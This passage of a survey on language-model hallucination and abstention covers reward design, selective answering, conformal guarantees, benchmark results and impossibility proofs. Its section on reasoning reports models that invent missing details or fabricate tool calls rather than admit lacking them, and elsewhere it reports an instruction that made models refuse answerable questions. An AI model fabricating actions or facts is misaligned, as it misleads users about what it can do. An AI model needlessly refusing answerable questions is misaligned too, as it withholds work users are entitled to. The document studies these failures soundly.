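Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the same model trained for accuracy alone. Its accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA, which was not used in training. The AUROC there rose from 0.56 to 0.70, above Grok 4's 0.66 but below GPT-5's 0.84.

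Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge. The SimpleQA results support this only in part. The model answered just 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its stated probabilities were far too high. With the threshold at 50%, the system correctly decided whether to give or withhold an answer for 54% of the questions. Correct answers withheld by mistake can account for at most 5.8 points of the remaining 46%, so the system still gave false answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with at least 79% before training.

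### Why answer rates collapse

Changing the reward for abstention gave only coarse control over how often models answered when Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind R-Tuning) tested it with TruthRL. When an abstention scored −1, the same as a false answer, the models answered almost everything. Raising the score to −0.9 abruptly reduced coverage, but further increases changed it little and not always in the expected direction. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points as the reward went from −0.5 to +0.5.

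Jha and colleagues saw a more extreme response in the small IBM model. On medical multiple-choice questions, it never abstained when an abstention scored −0.5, abstained on 78% of questions at 0, and abstained on all of them at +0.3. A larger model with 4 billion parameters changed more gradually, abstaining on 41% of questions at +0.3. On open-ended mathematics, rewards alone did not teach the small model to abstain, because it almost never produced "I don't know" and there were almost no abstentions to reward.

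Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for such collapses. In one of their simulations, the penalty for a false answer is 4.5, so the ideal model answers only if its chance of being right exceeds 82%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the ideal model would answer only the easy ones. However, a model that at first answers nearly everything can raise its score fastest by becoming more reluctant to answer in general, which also stops it from answering the easy questions.

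Rewards should correct this overshoot, but the correction disappears as the model answers less. If the model answers with probability a, the training signal on the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Standard training also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues show that the same factor multiplies this pull, so it vanishes too. Meanwhile, the average score rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

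The researchers reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, 94–97% of its answers were correct, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the score signal for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

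Comparing answers within a group during training can also erase the intended penalty. If a model abstains on seven of eight attempts at a question and answers falsely on the other, TruthRL's formula gives the false answer an advantage of −2.65 whether its penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A model that seldom answers therefore learns the 50% threshold that goes with a penalty of 1, even if the developer intended 90%.

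Collapse can occur only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues deliberately mixed their training questions to meet that condition. They suggest that TruthRL avoids a complete collapse because its penalty is only 1 and its training questions may be easy enough. They also prevent collapse by making the model answer every training question and learn a separate confidence score, then setting the confidence threshold after training. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage with 94% accuracy.

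The method has to reward correct answers as well as calibrated confidence. Otherwise, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

### Leaving the decision outside the model

Selective answering keeps the threshold out of training, so changing it immediately changes the share of questions answered. A hospital and a quiz website could therefore use the same model with different thresholds.

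Withholding uncertain answers can work only as well as the score used to measure uncertainty. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), about a quarter of the answers to which two open models gave a probability of at least 95% were wrong. Withholding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the score. The paper argues that training a model to follow instructions makes it more confident in right and wrong answers alike, leaving little difference in confidence between them.

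Some systems combine an instruction to abstain with an outside check. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested one on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The check averages three scores: agreement among three sampled answers, agreement across rephrasings of the question, and word overlap with any supplied text. It blocks an answer if the average falls below 0.45.

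The instruction alone eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made each model refuse one of ten answerable questions. The outside check never blocked an answerable question, but with the same two models it let through seven of ten answers based on contradictory sources. The models had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so the answers looked more reliable than they were. The combined system reduced hallucination to between 0% and 4%, but for the two stronger models it did no better than the instruction alone and made the same unnecessary refusals.

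In a further test of 100 questions with no supplied text, the weakest model followed the instruction to abstain only 62% of the time, and adding the check raised this to 100%. That result is weak evidence that the check can recognise what a model knows. Without a text to match, the overlap score is always zero, so an answer passes only if the other two scores add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. The test also counted all answers as hallucinations, even true ones.

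### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold so that the rate of false answers comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024, and Che and colleagues list it among the designs that avoid the training collapse, since it acts only after training. The developer collects n calibration questions with known answers and chooses a tolerable rate of false answers, α. For each possible threshold, k is the number of false answers that would get through. In the standard form of the method, the developer uses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

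(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 false answers, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the next answer being false. If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 questions in the combined set. The chance that the system answers it falsely is therefore at most 5%, averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

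The formula also requires α to be above zero, because (k + 1)/(n + 1) is still 1/(n + 1) when no false answer gets through. For 999 calibration questions, that is 0.1%. Adding questions lowers this limit but never brings it to zero, because no finite sample can rule out a confident error on the next question. Without further assumptions, a system can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on every question.

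In this form, the guarantee limits the hallucination rate over all questions, not the risk. At 50% coverage, a hallucination rate of 5% means a risk of 10%. The guarantee also averages over topics, so a system can meet it by being almost always right about capitals while often being wrong about minor officials. It does not hold if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set, which is also true of Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for image labels.

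The guarantee also doesn't ensure useful coverage. The earlier model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right, and its confidence signal has an AUROC of 0.81. To keep false answers to 1% of all questions, the threshold can let through only 10 of the 400 wrong answers. About 140 of the 600 correct answers would pass with them. The system would then meet its guarantee while answering only 15% of the questions, and nearly 7% of those answers would still be wrong.

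### Answering better or abstaining better

Abstention training often beats selective answering in published comparisons, but training can change a model's answers as well as its decisions to abstain. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects, comparing methods at the same coverage. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult.

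Their formula starts from the answers the model gave before any abstention method. Let r₀ be the share of those that were wrong, and let c be the coverage that both methods share. The risk of the answers that remain is then:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans measures answering ability as the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions it answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability as the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

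For example, suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it answers 600 questions, correcting 40 wrong answers and spoiling 10 right ones, so G_ans is 30/600, or 5%. The original model got 300 of the 400 declined questions wrong, so G_dis is 75%. Errors fall from 400 to 70, so the risk is 70/600, or 11.7%, which matches the formula's result.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with selective answering on the untrained model, using three different confidence signals.

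| Method | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.07% | 84.29% |
| Selective answering, token probability | 0% | 59.47% |
| Selective answering, P(True) | about 0% | 74.84% |
| Selective answering, semantic entropy | about 0% | 84.64% |

TruthRL seemed much better than the weakest signal at choosing when to abstain, but no better than semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from giving better answers, and that contribution was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set. The original model had correctly answered about one in six of the questions that TruthRL declined.

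The untrained model's answers already contained enough information for an outside program to pick out its failures about as well as the trained model did. This is evidence against the idea that abstention training teaches a model what it does not know. Training probably teaches the model to act on that information within a single reply, which is still useful because semantic entropy required ten additional answers to every question.

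The improvement in stated confidence that Wu and colleagues found fits this reading, since the model may have learned to put into words a signal it already carried. They mainly compared the model's stated confidence with that of other models, including a version of the same model trained only for accuracy, and with the estimates of a second network trained to predict the model's success. They did not compare it with semantic entropy or a similar signal that an outside program could extract from the original model. The partial transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA also fits this reading, because solving equations would not have taught the model which obscure facts it lacked.

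### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If the benefit of abstention training comes mainly from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a separate program to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They rewarded correct answers with +1 and everything else with −1, then trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict which answers were right.

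TAPS was compared with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed to prevent answer rates from collapsing. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training data. The table gives the average risk for two alternatives, both of which use a probe, when each has the same coverage as the abstention-trained model in its row.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Selective answering on the original model | TAPS |
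|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention scores +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention scores 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention scores −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had an average risk 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL, 8.1 below R-Tuning and 9.4 below UCPO. Its advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO is clear, and even selective answering on the original models beat both. Its lead over TruthRL is much weaker. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, and the lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had a risk 5 points lower. TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models. When semantic entropy replaced the probe, TAPS's overall lead over TruthRL shrank to 0.2 points.

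Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. Training a new probe on the updated model largely made up for this. Like R-Tuning's labels, the probe is therefore specific to one version of the model, but it is much easier to replace because a developer can refit a small classifier without retraining the model.

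The two approaches may also work together. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three question sets. Abstention training may contribute something that an outside signal doesn't provide, at least among the answers the model is most likely to give. But the probe could only withhold more answers, and couldn't recover answers to questions the TruthRL model had already abstained on.

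How much these methods can reduce risk depends heavily on the questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B with TAPS and semantic entropy answered 46% of questions and got 2.1% of those wrong. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the same model and method answered 41% and got 47% of those wrong.

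## The false answers that abstaining models still give

Most published trials of abstention methods use small open models, but *AA-Omniscience* shows how often the leading commercial models guess. In this test, Artificial Analysis asks each model difficult factual questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, and allows no search engine or other tools.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It does not mean that half of its answers were wrong. "Guess rate" is a clearer name. If a is accuracy over all questions and g is the guess rate, then:

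false answers as a share of all questions = g(1 − a)

At its high reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the rest (its "guess rate"), according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Out of every 100 questions, it therefore gave about 4.6 false answers and declined or only partly answered about 37.

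The table compares five models from autumn 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and ignore partial answers. Claude Fable 5.2's guess rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the models' published net scores, which are the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

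| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Guess rate | False answers per 100 questions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65–79% | 59% | 12–20 | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 4.6 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2.1 | 4% |

Fable gives almost six times as many false answers as Argon, but it also gives 31 more correct answers per 100 questions. Argon scores higher only if the penalty for a false answer is more than about three times the credit for a correct one. These figures measure the models' default behaviour, so they do not show which model would give fewer false answers if both answered the same share of questions.

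Among Google's own models, too, answering more questions comes with more false answers. Carbon gives about 12.5 more answers per 100 questions than Argon, and roughly one in five of those extra answers is false.

### How far the rates have fallen

Large reductions in false answers are possible. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many false answers as correct ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the same version of the test. At maximum effort, its guess rate was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's previous model, and its accuracy was slightly higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

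No listed model has reached a guess rate of zero. The lowest on the current leaderboard is 4%, for Argon and for Carbon at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, which is also very small and can store few facts, so it probably declined almost everything. Argon is more impressive because it answers about half of the questions, but it still gives 2.1 false answers per 100, or about 60 over the whole test.

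Published figures for the same model can differ partly because of the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Carbon's guess rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a report that omits the setting can seem to contradict another.

The other is a revision of the test in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. It warns against comparing scores across versions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Argon on the old version. Argon's guess rate fell by almost three-quarters on the new version, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%.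 Faulty questions may explain some of this. A cautious model makes few real errors, so mistakes in the answer key would account for a larger share of the errors recorded against it.

Mistakes in answer keys also limit how well any test can confirm that a model makes no errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a 2025 study by Gema and colleagues that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If even 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that never states a falsehood could still appear to hallucinate.

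### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Every question in *AA-Omniscience* has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain when no definite answer is possible, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets.

The questions fall into six kinds:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
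- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The question leaves out a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For example, a dog owner might say that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including one that asked for the weight or corrected a false assumption. A small language model sorted the replies, and it classified 88% of them correctly in a sample that people checked.

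Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost absent on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion, although larger models can usually recall far more facts. Recalling more facts does not by itself help a model detect that a question leaves out necessary information, such as a dog's weight.

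Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained an average of 24% less than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models do best. One test used school mathematics problems with everything deleted except the final question. Reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem they had made up.

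The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain. This supports the view of Nguyen and colleagues that models fail to act on some of their internal warning signs, at least for questions whose wording reveals the problem.

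### Why reasoning can reduce abstention

Training rewards are one likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, reduced it. This kind of training gives a model no reward for pointing out that a problem has no solution.

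The amount of reasoning also seems to matter. The researchers stopped one model's reasoning at points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning improved accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The model's weights were the same in every run, so the difference came from the reasoning. Carbon's higher guess rate at high effort fits this pattern, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its effort setting.

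A related failure affects models that can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that sends email. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who gave models tasks for which they had either no tool or only an irrelevant one. The models should have said that they lacked a suitable tool. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made them more likely to invent a tool call, and the problem grew as their training scores rose, even when they trained only on school mathematics without tools. Prompting a model to reason had a similar effect without further training.

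That result is worrying because the harm spread from mathematics to a different task. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* suggests that mathematics training taught the models to produce something even when they lacked what they needed. Yin and colleagues found no easy fix. Prompt instructions helped only slightly, and training on preferred responses reduced invented tool use but made the models less useful.

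The evidence does not show that reasoning and abstention are incompatible. The 24% figure comes from just two pairs of models, all now old. Argon had its 4% guess rate at its highest reasoning setting, though on questions that had answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain improved both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many unnecessary refusals. They doubt that such a prompt gives a model any real ability to reason about uncertainty, but it may still be enough for a developer who mainly wants fewer false answers.

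### Falsehoods with strong support

Artificial Analysis breaks down its results by subject, not by cause, so its figures do not show which kinds of error remain most often. Four causes are likely to persist even in cautious models, and each makes abstention fail in a different way.

Widely repeated falsehoods are the hardest for a confidence signal to catch. Suppose 90 of 100 training documents give the wrong date for a battle and 10 give the right one. A model that reproduces these proportions will state the wrong date with 90% confidence, which is enough to pass a 75% threshold. If the model answers ten times, there is about a 35% chance that every answer will give the wrong date, in which case semantic entropy will be zero. Better calibration to the training text would not help, because the text favours the wrong date. The developer would have to give more weight to reliable sources.

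Outdated facts cause the same problem, even if every document was correct when written. *AbstentionBench* includes questions whose answers changed after a model's training data ended. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less on these. A simple rule might work better here than a confidence score. If a model has today's date and its training cutoff, it can warn that a champion or a prime minister may have changed. It could also look up the current answer, although retrieved documents can also contain errors.

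### Familiar names with missing details

A model's training data can contain plenty about a person and almost nothing about the fact in question. Suppose a scientist appears in 1,000 training documents, but only one gives the title of her thesis. Her name will be familiar to the model, but the title is a singleton fact. The familiar name can then trigger an answer, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

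Errors about familiar people are also harder for readers to spot. A model that has learned a scientist's field, university and graduation year can invent a thesis title that fits all three, but it has no such details to draw on for an unfamiliar person.

Abstaining only on unfamiliar names would not prevent these errors, and abstaining on all names would make the model useless. The model needs a signal for each fact, and the one Ferrando and colleagues found was only moderately accurate.

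### False premises

A model may give a false answer when a question assumes something untrue. Marie Curie accepted both of her Nobel Prizes, so any reason given in answer to "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" would be false. In ordinary text, a reason usually follows a question like this, so the model is likely to give one. "I don't know" would also be a poor reply, because it leaves the false belief in place. The model should say that she accepted the prize.

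A program that checks only the claims in the reply could miss this error, because an answer such as "Curie disliked publicity" may be true on its own. Comparing repeated answers would catch the error if the model gave a different reason each time, but not if it always gave the same plausible reason.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall in their comparison, had difficulty with false premises. Reasoning may help, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with doubtful assumptions, though not across the whole benchmark. A model may not know an obscure birthday, but it can often state a fact that conflicts with a false premise, so it could correct the premise if it checked before answering.

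### Long answers

Tests that use short factual questions understate how often a model's page-long answers contain a false claim. Suppose an answer contains 50 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so about two in five such answers would contain at least one false claim.

| Reliability of each claim | All true in 10 claims | All true in 50 claims | All true in 200 claims |
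|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If errors were independent, each claim would need to be about 99.98% reliable, or wrong roughly once in 5,000, for a 99% chance that all 50 claims in an answer are true. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people may get a whole paragraph wrong. Clustering leaves more answers entirely correct, but it doesn't change the average number of false claims, which at 99% reliability per claim is one for every two answers of 50 claims.

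How much a single error matters depends on the use. A reader can often ignore a wrong date in a travel guide, but one invented case can discredit a legal brief. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test by the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Abstaining on part of a long answer helps more if the model can identify which claims are doubtful. Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, of which 40 are 99.9% reliable and ten are only 95% reliable. The complete answer has a 58% chance of being entirely true. Leaving out the ten doubtful claims raises that to 96%, but also removes nine or ten true statements. If all 50 claims are instead 99% reliable, leaving out ten raises the chance only from 61% to 67%.

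## Proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated, and what they leave open

Tests show that current models still give false answers, but they can't show that every future model must. Several researchers have tried to prove that stronger claim. Their theorems set different requirements for a system, and some assume that it can't abstain.

### Systems that must always answer

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a language model as any computer program that takes in a string of text and always returns another. It represents the truth as a function, f, that gives the one correct output for every input. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

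Their proof uses diagonalization. They number all the models in some family and all the possible questions, then choose the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

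Every model in the list is then wrong at least once. If questions can have many possible answers, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The list can include every existing language model at every stage of training.

The proof shows that some possible truth would make all these models hallucinate, but not that the actual facts about birthdays or capital cities would. Its definition of hallucination also includes any output other than the correct one, so "I don't know" usually counts as an error.

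Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can decline any number of questions without hallucinating. They add, correctly, that any answer it gives to a question outside its training data is wrong in some possible world, but that answer may still be right in the actual world.

Alan Turing's 1936 work gives a simpler proof for systems that must always answer. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that answers every such question with yes or no must therefore sometimes be wrong.

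### Abstention and full coverage

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, accepts that result and asks what changes when a system can abstain. The system replies to every question with Yes, No or Abstain in finite time. It is sound if it never gives a false Yes or No, and it covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to every question in the set. A system that always abstains is sound, so the interesting question is how much a sound system can cover.

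Let A be a set of questions whose correct answer is Yes, and B a set of questions whose correct answer is No. A set separates A from B if it contains everything in A and nothing in B. A and B are computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any set that separates them. This can happen even when one program can list the members of A one by one and another can do the same for B.

Imamura proves that no program can be sound and also cover both A and B when the two are computably inseparable. Suppose a program did, and let S be the set of questions to which it replies Yes. The program correctly replies Yes to every question in A and No to every question in B, so S contains all of A and nothing from B, and therefore separates them. But anyone could decide whether a question belongs to S by running the program, which contradicts the assumption that A and B are computably inseparable.

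A standard example of how the failure arises uses questions of the form "If this program receives its own text as input, does it print 0?" A covers the programs that print 0, and B covers those that print 1. For any system that replies to every such question with Yes, No or an abstention, we can write a program P that uses the system's replies. When P receives a program's text, it sends the system this question about that program. P then prints 1 if the system replies Yes, and 0 if it replies No or abstains.

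When P is given its own text and the system replies Yes, P prints 1, so the reply is false. If the system replies No, P prints 0, so that reply is false too. A sound system therefore has to abstain. P then prints 0, so the correct answer was Yes, and the system failed to give it.

Anyone can find the answer to this question by running P. A developer could add the answer to the system, but the improved system would have a new P. Every sound system must have infinitely many such gaps, because a developer could fill any finite number by hand.

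Imamura's own example comes from logic. It uses a consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The axioms prove some sentences, called theorems, and prove the negations of others, called refutable sentences. These two sets are computably inseparable, so no program can reply to every sentence in finite time while replying Yes to every theorem and No to every refutable sentence. This holds even if any reply is allowed for sentences that the axioms leave unsettled.

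The result changes if the program may run forever. It could go through all possible proofs in order, replying Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a refutation. It would never be wrong, and it would eventually answer every settled question, but it would search forever on an unsettled one. A user still waiting can't tell whether the question is settled. A time limit would turn the endless searches into abstentions, but the program would then miss every theorem whose proof takes too long to find. Imamura also shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a program that may run forever cannot be sound and cover both.

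The theorem does not apply to some parts of mathematics. A program can correctly decide every sentence about whole numbers that involves only addition, and every sentence in the elementary theory of the real numbers. Imamura notes that the existence of such a program does not show whether a deployed language model would get the answers right.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) finds a related obstacle in problems that look much easier. In this paper, a system reasons consistently if it solves a problem correctly regardless of how the problem is worded.

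In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own delivery rate. The task is to choose how long to give each treatment to minimize the total time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose between them takes the same time.

A problem's wording can give each rate as a fraction or as a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. If each problem has only one wording, some AI can solve them all. But an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited memory and computing time. Bastounis and colleagues call this the Consistent Reasoning Paradox.

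Roughly, the problem arises when the two rates are almost equal. Suppose the programs for the two rates have produced the same first thousand digits. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose is correct, but if they differ at the next digit, only the faster treatment should be used. An AI that always answers must do so after finitely many digits. Someone who has its code can write a rate program that runs a copy of the AI, waits for its answer, and then produces digits that make the answer wrong.

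The resulting question is not much longer than the AI's own code. In the programming language MATLAB, it is at most about 3,300 characters longer, and adding up to 12 more characters to each question is enough to make a trillion different questions of this kind.

A separate checker can't reliably catch these errors, even if it has a correct solution. When a problem has several correct solutions, knowing one doesn't settle whether another is also correct. A checker that uses randomness can't be right with a probability above 50% on every question either, so Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure". Their conclusion rules out a guarantee that covers every question, including those written to defeat the checker, but a confidence signal can still do much better than chance on the questions people normally ask.

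Allowing the AI to say "I don't know" removes the errors. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI exists that takes a question and a time limit and, within that limit, either says "I know" and gives a correct answer with a proof, or says "I don't know". Given enough time, it will find the solution if the problem has only one, but it always says "I don't know" if the rates are equal.

Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function, which is 1 for questions that the AI can eventually answer and 0 for those it never will. A program can approach this function from below by starting with 0 for every question and permanently changing the value to 1 when it finds a proved answer. Such functions belong to a class called Σ1. For the treatment problems, no program can compute the function outright, because it would have to recognise in finite time the questions the AI will never answer.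 The AI therefore needs a time limit, and it may give up on a question without knowing whether it could have answered it. They also prove that these problems are strictly easier than Turing's halting problem, so their result does not simply restate his.

This kind of "I don't know" means that the AI found no proof in the time allowed. A language model that has learned to abstain does so instead because it estimates that its answer is probably wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes the same distinction and adds that current models don't strictly fall under the theorem, because they don't reason consistently in the formal sense. Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI without such an "I don't know" function can never be trustworthy, but by "trustworthy" they mean never wrong, a standard that doctors and encyclopedias don't meet either.

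### Learning only from true statements

Another group of theorems concerns what a system can learn from examples. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for the true statements about the world. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a valid string that the adversary has not yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can always eventually stop making errors, though nobody knows in advance when.

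Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether the learner can also achieve breadth, the ability to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. A simple example shows why this is harder. Suppose the language contains either all the positive whole numbers or all but one of them. A learner that always names a number larger than any so far will make at most one mistake. But a learner with breadth has to decide whether it may say 17 before 17 has appeared. The number might be invalid, or the adversary might not have shown it yet, and seeing other valid numbers can't settle which.

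Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is very general. If examples alone can't identify which language the adversary picked, no system that writes one token at a time can eventually have full breadth and make no errors. The idea of the proof is that one could use such a system to test whether any string is valid, and so identify the language after all. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that, for most interesting collections of languages, examples alone aren't enough to identify the language. The theorem also covers models that use tools such as a code interpreter.

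In this game, a learner avoids errors by leaving many true things unsaid, much as an abstaining model does. It can avoid errors without this loss if it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucination without narrowing what a model can say. But the guarantee holds only as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, and correcting one person's birthday gives a model no information about anyone else's.

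Requirements weaker than full breadth are easier to meet. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that a learner can cover half of the language while making only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the adversary's examples may use up the rest.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let the learner keep making errors as long as they become ever rarer. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 10 errors in its first 1,024 outputs and only 20 in its first million or so. Allowing such errors helps most when the adversary permanently withholds much of the language. If the adversary reveals only a tenth of it, the best known guarantee is 5% coverage when errors must eventually stop, whereas Strauss and colleagues guarantee 90% when errors need only occur at a vanishing rate.

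The collection of possible truths may also be too large to put in a numbered list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that such collections can force a permanent error rate. For any rate above zero, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any learner from ever producing a correct string. The proofs do not show which collection resembles the facts about the real world, and the learner must produce a string at every step, so it cannot abstain.

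### Conflicting demands on an answer

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a conflict inside the model. Karpowicz describes answering as an auction in which the model's components bid to influence the reply. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Each component reports what it knows truthfully.
- The components' contributions balance, so the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied.
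- Every component with relevant knowledge has reason to take part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

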